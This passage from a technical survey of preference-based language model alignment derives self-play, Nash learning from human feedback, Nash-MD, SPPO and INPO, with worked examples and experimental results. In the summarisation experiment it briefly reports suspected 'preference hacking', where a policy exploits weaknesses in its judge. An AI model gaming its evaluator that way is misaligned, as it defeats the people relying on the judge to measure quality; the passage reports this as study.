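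The two regrets are then equal, so the average policy π̄ is a minmax winner up to an error of 2 · Regret(T)/T. We can also see this without the second player. A policy always has a win rate of 1/2 against itself, so in self-play

Regret(T) = T · max_y P(y ≻ π̄) − T/2,

and rearranging gives

gap(π̄) = 2 · max_y P(y ≻ π̄) − 1 = 2 · Regret(T)/T.

The theorem works with any no-regret algorithm, including ordinary gradient descent. With multiplicative weights, the self-play update is

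π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

Take the running example, starting from the uniform policy with η = 1. The win rates against the uniform policy are 0.567 for A and 0.467 for both B and C. The three factors are e^0.567 = 1.762, e^0.467 = 1.595 and 1.595 again, so

π₂ = (1.762, 1.595, 1.595) / 4.952 ≈ (0.356, 0.322, 0.322).

So far the update agrees with the Bradley–Terry scores. In the second round, however, A is more common. Because C beats A and B usually loses to A, C's win rate rises to 0.471 and B's falls to 0.458. The next policy is about (0.379, 0.308, 0.313), whereas fixed scores would have kept B and C equally likely in every round.

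Continuing the calculation gives the following policies, with probabilities in the order A, B, C.

| Round | Policy in that round | Its gap | Average policy so far | Its gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.133 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.133 |
| 10 | 0.52, 0.18, 0.30 | 0.050 | 0.43, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.097 |
| 30 | 0.38, 0.04, 0.57 | 0.060 | 0.48, 0.14, 0.38 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.15, 0.14, 0.71 | 0.196 | 0.38, 0.11, 0.50 | 0.031 |
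| 70 | 0.32, 0.40, 0.28 | 0.180 | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 | 0.006 |

After 70 rounds, the average policy is close to the exact winner, which has probabilities of one third, one sixth and one half. The policy in round 70 is worse than the uniform starting policy, because the policies circle the winner from round to round instead of settling on it. A becomes common, then C takes over because it beats A, then B gains because it beats C, and A returns. Over a full cycle, these deviations from the winner largely cancel in the average.

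### How the number of responses enters

Substituting the regret bound into the theorem gives gap(π̄) ≤ √(2 ln n / T), so a gap of ε needs at most

T = 2 ln n / ε²

rounds. For a gap of 0.1, that is 220 rounds with three responses, about 1,400 with a thousand, and about 433,000 with every possible 200-token response from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each round is still impossible to carry out exactly in the last case, because the update needs a win rate for every response.

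Training starts from a reference policy that already favours sensible text, which should help. If π₁ = π_ref, the same proof bounds the win rate of any competing policy π against the average:

P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + η/8 + KL(π‖π_ref) / (ηT).

When the competitor is the minmax winner, the number of rounds therefore grows with KL(winner‖π_ref) instead of ln n. In the three-response example, the winner's divergence from the uniform policy is 0.087, while ln 3 is 1.10. But this bound only limits how often the winner beats the average policy. A small duality gap requires a similar limit for every response. For a single response y, the KL term becomes ln(1/π_ref(y)), which can be very large if the reference policy rarely produces y.

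In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) apply the 1999 analysis to language models and state that the average policy converges at a rate of 1/√T. This rate omits the largest of these logarithms, which their proof treats as "a (large) constant". If the reference policy gives a good 200-token response an average probability of 0.78 per token, the logarithm is about 50. Limiting that response to a 55% win rate against the average policy (a gap of 0.1) could then take up to 10,000 rounds, whereas Wu and colleagues trained for three.

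One can also apply the update one token at a time. Swamy and colleagues do this for sequential decisions in general by running a separate no-regret learner at every point where the policy must choose. A language model would need one learner for each possible beginning of a response, and each learner would weight next tokens by the expected win rate of the finished response. Each learner would choose only among the tokens in the vocabulary, but there are far too many beginnings to list, and the guarantee is weaker because it adds up the regret from every step. With H decisions and m options at each, their bound on the duality gap after T rounds is 4H · √(ln m / T). For 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would take about 690 million rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.1. They therefore treat the complete response as a single move when fine-tuning language models, as the formulas above do.

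When one option clearly dominates, self-play finds it at a faster rate. Suppose that one option beats every other with a margin of at least Δ, meaning a win rate of at least 1/2 + Δ/2, and that no margin among the others exceeds Δ. Swamy and colleagues prove that, with η = 1, the gap of the average policy is at most

(1 + 2n ln T) / (ΔT)

after T rounds. The dominant option never has less probability than any other, so it always has at least 1/n. Each round therefore shrinks the others relative to it by at least a fixed factor, and their probabilities fall exponentially. The price is that n now appears directly instead of through its logarithm. With three options and Δ = 0.2, the fast bound becomes tighter than the general one only after about 50,000 rounds. For a language model with an astronomical number of responses, it gives no useful limit. The result mainly answers a worry about easy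 problems: preparing for cycles doesn't condemn the method to the slower 1/√T rate when there are none.

### Why the average is hard to use

The theorem applies to the *average iterate*, the mixture of all policies produced during training, but ordinary training keeps only the *last iterate*, the final policy. For three responses, averaging means adding up three columns of numbers. For language models, the simplest way to sample from the average is to keep every version, pick one at random for each prompt, and use it to generate the whole response. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 10,000 versions would take up 160 terabytes.

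Averaging the parameters doesn't solve the problem, because a network with averaged parameters doesn't generally produce the average of the original networks' distributions. Averaging their next-token probabilities equally also fails, because in the true mixture, a network that was unlikely to have written the text so far should have less influence on the next token.

Swamy and colleagues observe that a weighted average can always reduce a mixture to one policy, but they assume that the set of available policies contains all such averages. This is true of a table of probabilities. A neural network would need further training to imitate the mixture, with errors of its own. Their practical algorithm doesn't attempt this and returns whichever single policy did best on validation data, so the theorem doesn't cover what it returns. (They mention that a different no-regret algorithm, optimistic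 mirror descent, can make the last iterate converge as well.)

### Share of wins as a reward

The self-play update needs P(y ≻ π_t), the win rate of a response against the current policy. The practical method estimates it by sampling:

1. Take a prompt and draw K responses from the current policy.
2. Ask the judge to compare every pair.
3. Give each response a reward equal to its share of wins against the other K − 1.
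4. Use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to make responses with high rewards more likely, then start again with the new policy.

Standard algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) can replace the exact update because they approximate natural policy gradient, which coincides with multiplicative weights for certain kinds of policy. In self-play, a response's reward depends on what the policy currently produces rather than on a fixed learned score, so the same response can earn a high reward early in training and a low one later, once the policy more often produces responses that beat it.

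The reward is noisy when K is small. If the true win rate is p and the judge returns one verdict per comparison, the share of wins has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/(K − 1)). For evenly matched responses this is 0.5 with K = 2, 0.25 with K = 5 and 0.05 with K = 101. In the first round of the running example, A's win rate is 0.567 and B's is 0.467. If each faces four random opponents, B gets the higher reward about a quarter of the time. More samples reduce the noise, but increasing K from 5 to 101 raises the number of comparisons per prompt from 10 to 5,050.

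Small samples are tolerable because the estimate is right on average. If each update is small, errors in different rounds tend to cancel, so noise requires more rounds but doesn't pull the policy towards the wrong answer. Swamy and colleagues prove that even one comparison per round is enough to keep a rate of roughly 1/√T for a finite set of options. Their proof divides each comparison's result by the probability of the response it concerns, so that rare responses count for more when they appear, and it also gives every option a small probability in every round. Neither device suits a language model, because dividing by such tiny probabilities would produce enormous numbers and uniform exploration would produce gibberish.

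Wu and colleagues tested the effect of K on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using a small trained judge called PairRM. In both versions of the test, they drew five responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. One version estimated the win rates of those two responses from all five, and the other from just the two. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, the first version had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.8% after one round of training, and the second had 23.9%. After three rounds, the figures were 28.5% and 28.3%. Estimating from fewer responses made little difference, although PairRM had already removed some of the noise by selecting the best and worst from five.

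Human judges can't keep up with a policy that changes after every comparison. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the policy fixed while people judge a batch of pairs. The regret guarantee still holds as long as the batch size grows more slowly than √T.

### The experiments

Swamy and colleagues call their method Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). They tested it on a three-option choice and on simulated robots, where a response is a *trajectory*, the full record of one attempt at a task. These tasks have no prompt, so the program keeps a queue of recent trajectories, usually between 10 and 100, and rewards each new one by the share of comparisons it wins against those in the queue. It then divides this reward equally among the trajectory's steps.

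The baseline fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons and uses them as the reward. It keeps updating the scores during training, which makes it a stronger baseline than the usual method of fitting them once. Freezing the scores partway through training consistently lowered performance.

The first test used three options in a cycle. Each of three groups of judges cared about only one pair of options, and changing the groups' sizes moved the minmax winner, which a formula gives exactly. SPO trained a small neural network for 50 million steps, using PPO and a queue of 1,000. Its choices, averaged over the whole run, almost exactly matched the winner across the range of group sizes. The score-based method usually settled on one option. Frequent updates might in theory have let it follow the cycle, but training became unstable when the researchers tried them.

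The second test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. The judge compared attempts only by where the robot finished. An attempt lost to one that finished in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and finishing further from the centre was better up to a distance of 10. Every direction therefore loses to another. The exact winner is too hard to compute, but by symmetry it should spread its finishing points evenly around the circle. Over 60 million steps, the robot's finishing point swept around a circle with a radius of about 10, and the pattern held across ten runs. Both cyclic tests measured averages over training, so they are good evidence for the theorem but much weaker evidence about the single policy that the practical algorithm returns, which may favour one direction and lose to a policy that finishes in the next slice.

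The other tests had no cycles. In a set of standard robot control tasks, the judge always preferred the trajectory with the higher true reward, which should suit the score-based method perfectly. SPO learned at least as fast, using about 1 million comparisons to the baseline's 2.5 million, although the researchers hadn't tried to minimise the number for either method.

When the judge's verdicts were randomly reversed with a fixed probability, SPO did about as well as the baseline on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A fitted score pools evidence from many comparisons, which averages out mistakes, whereas SPO passes each verdict straight into the reward. The researchers suggest that training a model to predict the preference probabilities might close the gap, but they didn't test it.

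The final test used *non-Markovian* preferences, which depend on the history of an attempt as well as its current state. The judge preferred attempts with more total reward, provided that the last quarter of the attempt earned no more than a fixed limit. A robot that earned reward at a steady pace could collect at most four times the limit, so a higher total meant that it had learned to earn quickly and then slow down. SPO consistently exceeded four times the limit, while the score-based method often struggled to. However, the score-based method had to score each step without information about earlier steps, so the test mainly shows a weakness of step-by-step scores. A single score for the whole attempt could have represented this preference.

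None of these experiments used a language model. Swamy and colleagues left that to later work and noted that it would require sampling more responses per prompt. A reward model can score a single response, but calculating a share of wins takes at least two. Queues of old responses can't supply the others, because responses to different prompts aren't alternatives to each other.

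## Nash learning from human feedback and the regularised game (2023 to 2024)

In December 2023, Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the preference game to language models in an approach they called *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), after the Nash equilibrium. It follows standard RLHF but replaces the reward model with a model that compares two responses, and seeks an equilibrium instead of the highest average score. They also kept RLHF's KL penalty and built it into the game. The penalty damps the circling that self-play showed on A, B and C, so the final policy itself converges, without the need to store thousands of earlier versions.

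### A judge that reads two responses

The judge is a language model that receives a text, two summaries of it, and an instruction to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. The function σ turns one number from the model's output layer into a probability. A model that follows instructions can attempt this without further training, so the judge starts from a reasonable guess. Munos and colleagues then trained it on 92,820 human comparisons. On a test set of high-confidence verdicts, a 3-billion-parameter judge agreed with people about 78% of the time at its best, while a reward model of the same size reached about 76%. An 11-billion-parameter judge did only slightly better than the smaller judge.

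Two points of accuracy is a small gain, and it doesn't show that the data contained cycles. A stronger argument is that Bradley–Terry scores depend on which responses are compared, while P(y ≻ y') is the same however often the pair is sampled. So as the policy changes, developers can keep the judge and add new comparisons, but they would have to refit Bradley–Terry scores. With limited data, the judge is still reliable only for the kinds of responses it was trained on.

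### A population that shifts slightly

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also suits a divided population better than the highest-scoring response does. Their example has three responses, X, Y and Z, and three groups of people. The first group always prefers Y to X, the second always prefers X to Z, and the third always prefers Z to Y. Each group is indifferent on every other pair. The first group makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two make up 1/3 + ε/2 each.

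When ε is zero, the minmax winner gives each response a third of the time. For other values, it gives X and Y with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and Z with probability 1/3 − ε, so a small change in the population produces a small change in the policy. The fitted scores rank X first when ε is positive and Y first when ε is negative. A policy that maximises the score therefore switches from always giving X to always giving Y when the first group grows past one third.

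The jump disappears when RLHF includes its own KL penalty. With ε = 0.02, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.05, the score-trained policy outputs X about 47% of the time, Z 32% and Y 21%. This policy is more lopsided than the minmax winner, but it changes smoothly with ε.

The minmax winner also shifts oddly as ε rises from zero. The third group grows, but its favourite response, Z, loses probability, while the first group shrinks and its favourite, Y, gains. By the formula for three-response cycles, Z's weight is the margin between X and Y, which the first group creates. The example is good evidence that the equilibrium is stable and spreads its probability, but weaker evidence that each group gets a share in proportion to its size.

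### The penalised payoff

In the *regularised game*, each player pays for straying from the reference policy:

P_τ(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − τ · KL(π‖π_ref) + τ · KL(π'‖π_ref).

The number τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in RLHF. The two players' payoffs still add up to one, so the game remains symmetric with value 1/2. As in RLHF, the penalty guards against a judge that is accurate only near the reference policy, a reason also given in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024). Munos and colleagues add that developers may know the reference policy to be safe.

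To find the equilibrium, hold the opponent fixed at π'. The player then maximises an average of P(y ≻ π') minus τ · KL(π‖π_ref), which is the RLHF objective with the win rate against π' as the score. The exact solution of that objective, which Zeng and colleagues state for any fixed score, gives the best reply to π':

b(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π')/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting b back into the objective shows why. For every policy π, the objective equals τ ln Z − τ · KL(π‖b), which is largest when π = b and smaller for anything else.

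At a symmetric equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself, so

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

Most of the later algorithms are designed to find this fixed point. It looks like the RLHF solution, except that the "score" depends on the policy itself. Economists call this policy a *quantal response equilibrium*, which models players who usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as the target of all the NLHF algorithms it discusses.

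### Why there is only one equilibrium

The original game can have several minmax winners, but the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. It has at least one because the payoff is concave in the first player's policy and convex in the second's, which is enough for a general minimax theorem. For uniqueness, suppose that two policies π and ρ both satisfy the fixed-point equation. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives, for every response,

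ln π(y) − ln ρ(y) = [P(y ≻ π) − P(y ≻ ρ)]/τ + constant.

Multiply both sides by π(y) − ρ(y) and add up over all responses. The constant disappears because both policies sum to one. The left side becomes KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π), and the right side becomes

[P(π ≻ π) − P(π ≻ ρ) − P(ρ ≻ π) + P(ρ ≻ ρ)]/τ = [1/2 − 1 + 1/2]/τ = 0.

Both divergences must therefore be zero, so π = ρ. The players also can't use different policies at equilibrium, because equilibrium policies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so each of the two would have to satisfy the equation against itself. Munos and colleagues use a more general theorem, but their proof uses the same cancellation of the preference terms.

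The uniform policy was one of several minmax winners in the earlier example with four responses. If the reference policy is also uniform, the regularised game selects the uniform policy for every value of τ, because every response has the same win rate against it and therefore the same exponential factor.

The exponential factor in the fixed point is never zero, so the regularised winner can give every response that the reference policy can, and no others. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves the same for conversations with several turns. Unlike a minmax winner of the original game, the regularised winner can make a bad response rare but cannot rule it out.

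### What the penalty costs

With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the regularised winner for A, B and C is about (0.44, 0.20, 0.37). The win rates of A, B and C against this policy are 0.522, 0.442 and 0.505. Dividing these by 0.1, taking exponentials and normalising the results gives the same policy.

A beats this policy about 52% of the time, but an opponent gains nothing in the regularised game by switching to A. Always giving A has a divergence of ln 3 from the uniform policy, which brings a penalty of 0.110, while the other player's penalty is 0.005. The opponent's payoff is therefore 0.522 − 0.110 + 0.005 = 0.417, below 1/2. The table shows other values of τ, with the duality gap of the original game in the last column.

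| τ | A, B, C | Strongest opponent | Its win rate | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36, 0.32, 0.32 | A | 0.564 | 0.127 |
| 0.3 | 0.40, 0.28, 0.32 | A | 0.552 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.37 | A | 0.522 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 0.41, 0.16, 0.42 | C | 0.508 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.35, 0.16, 0.49 | C | 0.503 | 0.006 |
| no penalty | 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 | all three tie | 0.500 | 0 |

The gap shrinks to zero as τ does, whereas the policy trained on Bradley–Terry scores had a gap of at least 0.067 for every β. As τ falls, A's share first rises above its final value and then falls back, because a strong penalty leaves B common and A does well against B.

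For long responses the cost can be much larger. No opponent earns more than 1/2 in the regularised game, and rearranging that condition gives

P(y ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 + τ · ln(1/π_ref(y)).

The good but rare response from the discussion of self-play had a logarithm of about 50. With τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose for their experiments, the bound allows that response to beat the regularised winner up to 90% of the time. The true figure may be far lower, but the equilibrium condition doesn't guarantee that it is.

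Reducing τ tightens the guarantee. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, start from a uniform reference policy over n responses and set τ = ε/(4 ln n) to reach a gap of ε in the original game. For a gap of 0.1, τ is 0.023 if there are three responses and about 0.00001 if n counts every possible 200-token response. Later methods remove the bias from regularisation by updating the reference policy during training.

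### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues introduced Nash-MD, an algorithm to find the regularised winner. "MD" stands for *mirror descent*, a family of methods that includes the multiplicative weights update. Each round uses a step size η and has three steps.

1. *Mix.* Form the geometric mixture of the current and reference policies,

   π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ).

2. *Play.* Find the win rate of every response against the mixture, P(y ≻ π̃_t).

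3. *Update.* Start from the mixture and favour the responses that beat it,

   π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π̃_t)).

A geometric mixture averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so one round amounts to

ln π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) ln π_t(y) + ητ ln π_ref(y) + η · P(y ≻ π̃_t) + constant.

In plain self-play, a win in the first round counts as much as a win in the latest one. Nash-MD multiplies everything it has accumulated by 1 − ητ in each round, so older wins count for less, and this damps the circling.

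Ordinary mirror descent on the regularised game differs only in the second step, where it plays against the current policy π_t instead of the mixture. Playing against the mixture makes the proof of convergence short, but *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that the final policy also converges under mirror descent with a carefully chosen step size.

### Why the last policy converges

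Let π\* be the regularised winner, and suppose that ητ is at most 1. The theorem states that each round satisfies

KL(π\*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\*‖π_t) + 2η².

The proof follows the distance to π\* through one round.

1. *Mixing.* The logarithm of π̃_t is a weighted average of two logarithms, minus a normalising constant. After bounding the constant, Munos and colleagues get

   KL(π\*‖π̃_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π\*‖π_t) + ητ · [KL(π\*‖π_ref) − KL(π̃_t‖π_ref)].

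2. *Updating.* A standard result on mirror descent gives

   KL(π\*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π\*‖π̃_t) + η · [1/2 − P(π\* ≻ π̃_t)] + 2η².

   The 1/2 is the mixture's win rate against itself.

3. *Combining.* Put the first inequality into the second. The preference term and the two KL terms together make

   η · [1/2 − P_τ(π\* ≻ π̃_t)].

   This can't be positive, because π\* earns at least 1/2 against every policy in the regularised game. Dropping it leaves the theorem.

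The third step shows why the algorithm plays against the mixture π̃_t. Mixing leaves a penalty term for π̃_t, which combines with the preference term to form the regularised payoff only if the opponent in the preference term is also π̃_t.

With a constant step size, the distance shrinks geometrically until the error terms balance it, and the bound then levels off at 2η/τ. Removing this floor requires smaller and smaller steps. With η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), induction gives

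KL(π\*‖π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

This bound includes neither the number of responses nor the smallest reference probability. According to Munos and colleagues, the guarantee for the multi-turn algorithm, which plays against the current policy, does depend on the smallest probability.

The number of rounds needed rises steeply as τ falls, though. Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01, at which no win rate differs by more than about 7 percentage points, takes 80,000 rounds with τ = 0.1 and 12.5 million with τ = 0.008. If τ has to shrink as ln n grows to get near a minmax winner of the original game, the bound again depends on the number of responses, n.

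The bound is pessimistic. Hoeffding's lemma, which gave the regret bound for multiplicative weights, also works in the second step, where it reduces the error from 2η² to η²/8 and makes the final bound sixteen times smaller. Actual errors can be smaller still. On A, B and C with τ = 0.1 and a constant η = 1, Nash-MD settles at about (0.449, 0.192, 0.359), compared with a regularised winner of (0.437, 0.196, 0.366). The divergence between them is about 0.0003, while the theorem with the paper's constant allows a divergence of up to 20. The remaining error arises because Nash-MD finds the best reply to the mixture, which is slightly closer to the reference policy than the current policy is.

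Zhou and colleagues observed the same floor in simulations of small games, where Nash-MD with a constant step size improved geometrically and then stopped short of the equilibrium.

### From tables to neural networks

The theorem assumes a table with one adjustable probability per response. For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient, which samples responses and adjusts the network's parameters to make good ones more likely. They call this version *Nash-MD-PG*. Each step draws a prompt, a response y from the current policy and a response y' from an opponent, and then moves the parameters in the direction

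∇ ln π(y) · [P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Moving along the gradient ∇ ln π(y) makes y more likely, and the bracket sets the size and sign of the step. Suppose that y has a 70% chance of beating y', and that the current policy is e^10 times as likely to produce y as the reference policy. With τ = 0.008, the bracket is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.12, so the step makes y more likely. Subtracting 1/2 reduces noise without changing the average direction. A single human verdict of 1 or 0 can replace P(y ≻ y'), so no trained judge is needed if people can answer immediately.

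The opponent is a geometric mixture that gives weight λ to the reference policy and 1 − λ to the current one. If λ = 0, the method is self-play, which Online IPO later turned into a loss function. If λ = 1, the policy trains against the fixed reference policy and learns a best reply to it, which another policy may easily beat.

Nash-MD-PG takes one gradient step per round, whereas the exact Nash-MD update solves an optimisation problem. Nash-MD-PG also sets the weight λ separately from τ, while the theorem fixes it at ητ. The combination that did best in the experiments, λ = 0.125 with τ = 0.008, would therefore correspond to a step size η of about 16, for which the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

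The third difference is in how the opponent generates responses. Sampling from a geometric mixture of whole responses would require a sum over all possible responses, so the program mixes the two models' next-token probabilities at every step. This produces a different distribution because it ignores how the models differ on later tokens. The true mixture gives a beginning less weight if the two models assign different probabilities to its continuations. Munos and colleagues left the size of this error to future work.

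A second algorithm, *Nash-EMA-PG*, imitates fictitious play. Its opponent is a network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of past parameters, which gives older versions progressively less weight. Earlier work in deep learning had suggested that such a network might reasonably approximate the mixture of the past policies, although averaging parameters isn't equivalent to mixing policies.

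Neither algorithm was published with a convergence proof. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) later proved that a self-play policy gradient converges under conditions that include a sufficiently strong penalty.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the algorithms on summarising Reddit posts. Every policy started from the same T5X-L model, already trained to imitate example summaries, which was also the reference policy. The 3-billion-parameter judge supplied the preferences. The RLHF baseline used the reward model of the same size, with β = 0.05 chosen from five values. All policies trained for 10,000 steps.

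A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the finished policies in pairs. It used 2,000 samples for each pair, which gives a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. The table shows how often each policy won.

| Policy | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play (λ = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Nash-MD-PG, λ = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
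| Nash-MD-PG, λ = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG, λ = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Nash-MD-PG, λ = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Nash-MD-PG, λ = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| Nash-MD-PG, λ = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| Best reply to the starting model (λ = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| Nash-EMA-PG, final policy | 97.0% | 46.8% | 44.5% |
| Nash-EMA-PG, averaged parameters | 97.7% | 47.7% | 46.4% |

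(The Nash-EMA-PG rows are for a decay of 0.999. With 0.9995, the final policy did worse and the averaged one slightly better.)

The policy with λ = 0.125 beat every other policy in the experiment. If those policies were the only moves in the game, always choosing it would be the minmax winner. However, performance drops at λ = 0.25 and recovers at 0.375 by more than the margin of error, so chance differences between training runs may matter as much as small changes in λ.

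Training only against the starting model produced a policy that performed poorly, even against the starting model itself. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy exploits weaknesses in the judge. The fixed opponent may also have been too weak, because once almost every response beats it, the comparisons provide little information about which responses are best.

The comparison with RLHF depended on the judge. Under the training judge, with KL penalties included, self-play scored 74% against RLHF, but PaLM 2 Large rated the two about equal. Some of the apparent advantage therefore came from the penalties or from preferences peculiar to the training judge. Nash-MD-PG with λ = 0.125 ranked first under both judges. No humans rated the summaries, and Munos and colleagues say they didn't fully tune the methods and weren't trying to show that one was superior.

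The experiment also does not test cyclic preferences, the case for which the game was designed. All the majorities larger than the margin of error fit a single ranking of the policies, so a score for each policy could have reproduced them. Preferences between individual summaries might still form cycles, but the comparison of policies does not depend on whether they do.

Zhou and colleagues later got much weaker results from Nash-MD-PG. They used the implementation in a popular open-source library to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about safety. The best versions beat the starting model only 55% of the time. Their own implementation of Nash-MD, which follows the exact update more closely, reached 73%. They were promoting a competing algorithm, but they evaluated both implementations with the same judge and prompts, so the gap suggests that much of Nash-MD's performance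 depends on how closely the training follows the exact update.

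## Turning the equilibrium update into a training loss (2024 to 2026)

The exact self-play update divides by Z_t, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. Without Z_t, even a response's exact win rate isn't enough to determine the probability it should have in the next round.

In 2024, several groups turned the update into a *loss function*, a quantity computed from sampled responses and reduced by gradient descent. One group replaced ln Z_t with a constant. The others compared two responses to the same prompt, which removes Z_t from the equation.

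### SPPO: a constant in place of the normaliser

Taking logarithms of the exact update gives

ln(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − ln Z_t.

Wu and colleagues treat this as a regression problem. Their method, SPPO, replaces ln Z_t with η/2 and trains the policy to minimise the average of

[ln(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)]²

over responses drawn from π_t, where P̂ is the win rate estimated from a few samples. A response that wins more than half the time should become more likely, and one that ties should keep its probability.

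In the first round on A, B and C, with a uniform policy and η = 1, A wins 56.7% of the time, so its regression target is 0.567 − 0.5 = 0.067. The targets for B and C are both −0.033. The exact update changes the log-probabilities by 0.0655 for A and −0.0345 for B and C, so using the constant 0.5 causes an error of about 0.001.

The constant works because a policy's win rate against itself is always 1/2. Z_t is the average of exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) over the policy's own responses, so the average exponent is η/2. Since the exponential function is convex, ln Z_t is at least η/2, and by Hoeffding's lemma it is at most η/2 + η²/8. For small η, ln Z_t exceeds η/2 by about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. The constant is therefore a good approximation if η is small or the policy's responses all have similar win rates.

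Wu and colleagues give a different reason for replacing ln Z_t with the constant η/2. If a single fair coin flip fixed the winner of each pair, ln Z_t would approach η/2 as the number of sampled responses grew. But every response's win rate would also approach 1/2, so the constant would become exact only as every target approached zero, leaving nothing to learn.

Neither argument applies to their experiments, which used η = 1,000. With that value, the target for A in the example with A, B and C would be 66.7, but A's log-probability can rise by at most ln 3, or 1.10. Long responses can also have unreachable targets. A response that wins 60% of the time has a target of 100, but if its current log-probability is −50, as in the earlier 200-token example, raising its probability to 1 would add only 50.

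Wu and colleagues' comparison with policy gradients offers a better explanation of why training can still work. At the start of a round, the average gradient moves the policy in the direction

average of ∇ ln π(y) · [P(y ≻ π_t) − c],

where c is the constant. The choice of c makes no difference to this average, because the average of ∇ ln π(y) over the policy's own responses is zero. A poor constant therefore doesn't bias the first steps, and training can improve the policy without coming near its targets. With η = 1,000, SPPO is closer to a policy gradient that uses the win rate as its reward than to an exact multiplicative weights update.

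In each round, PairRM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters, ranks five responses to each prompt, and the policy trains on the best and worst with this squared loss. The new policy then generates the responses for the next round. Training on only two responses per prompt departs from the derivation, which averages over all of the policy's responses.

### INPO: cancelling the normaliser in pairs

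The other way round the problem comes from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a 2023 method for training on comparisons without a separate reward model. The RLHF solution π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) implies that

r(y) − r(y') = β · [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − ln(π(y')/π_ref(y'))].

The normalising constant is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the difference. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences.

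The same subtraction works on the self-play update:

ln(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) − ln(π_{t+1}(y')/π_t(y')) = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)].

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, apply it to the regularised game. Their method, INPO, uses mirror descent against the current policy, so the exact update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ητ) · π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

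(They write 1/η for the step size that is called η here.) For any candidate policy π, define

g(y) = ln π(y) − ητ ln π_ref(y) − (1 − ητ) ln π_t(y).

The exact update satisfies g(y) − g(y') = η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y' ≻ π_t)] for every pair of responses. A squared loss could enforce this, but would still require two win rates per pair.

INPO replaces the win rates with a single verdict. It draws y and y' independently from π_t, asks the judge which is better, and minimises

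[g(winner) − g(loser) − η/2]².

The two losses have the same minimiser, for the following reasons.

1. *Expand the square.* The squared difference between g(winner) and g(loser) is the same whichever response wins, and (η/2)² is a constant. The verdict therefore only affects the term −η · [g(winner) − g(loser)].

2. *Average over verdicts.* The response y wins with probability P(y ≻ y') and loses otherwise, so the average of g(winner) − g(loser) is [2P(y ≻ y') − 1] · [g(y) − g(y')].

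3. *Average over pairs.* Both responses come from π_t, so averaging P(y ≻ y') over y' gives P(y ≻ π_t). The term becomes −4η times the average of g(y) · [P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2]. Expanding the loss with exact win rates gives the same term.

For A, B and C with η = 1, the average target for a pair is P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, which is 0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.1 for C over A. No values of g can match all three targets, because the preferences form a cycle. Under a uniform policy, the least-squares fit gives each response the average of its own targets. For A this is (0 + 0.3 − 0.1)/3 = 0.067, where the zero is A's target against itself. B and C both get −0.033. These are the SPPO targets, which INPO reaches without estimating any win rate.

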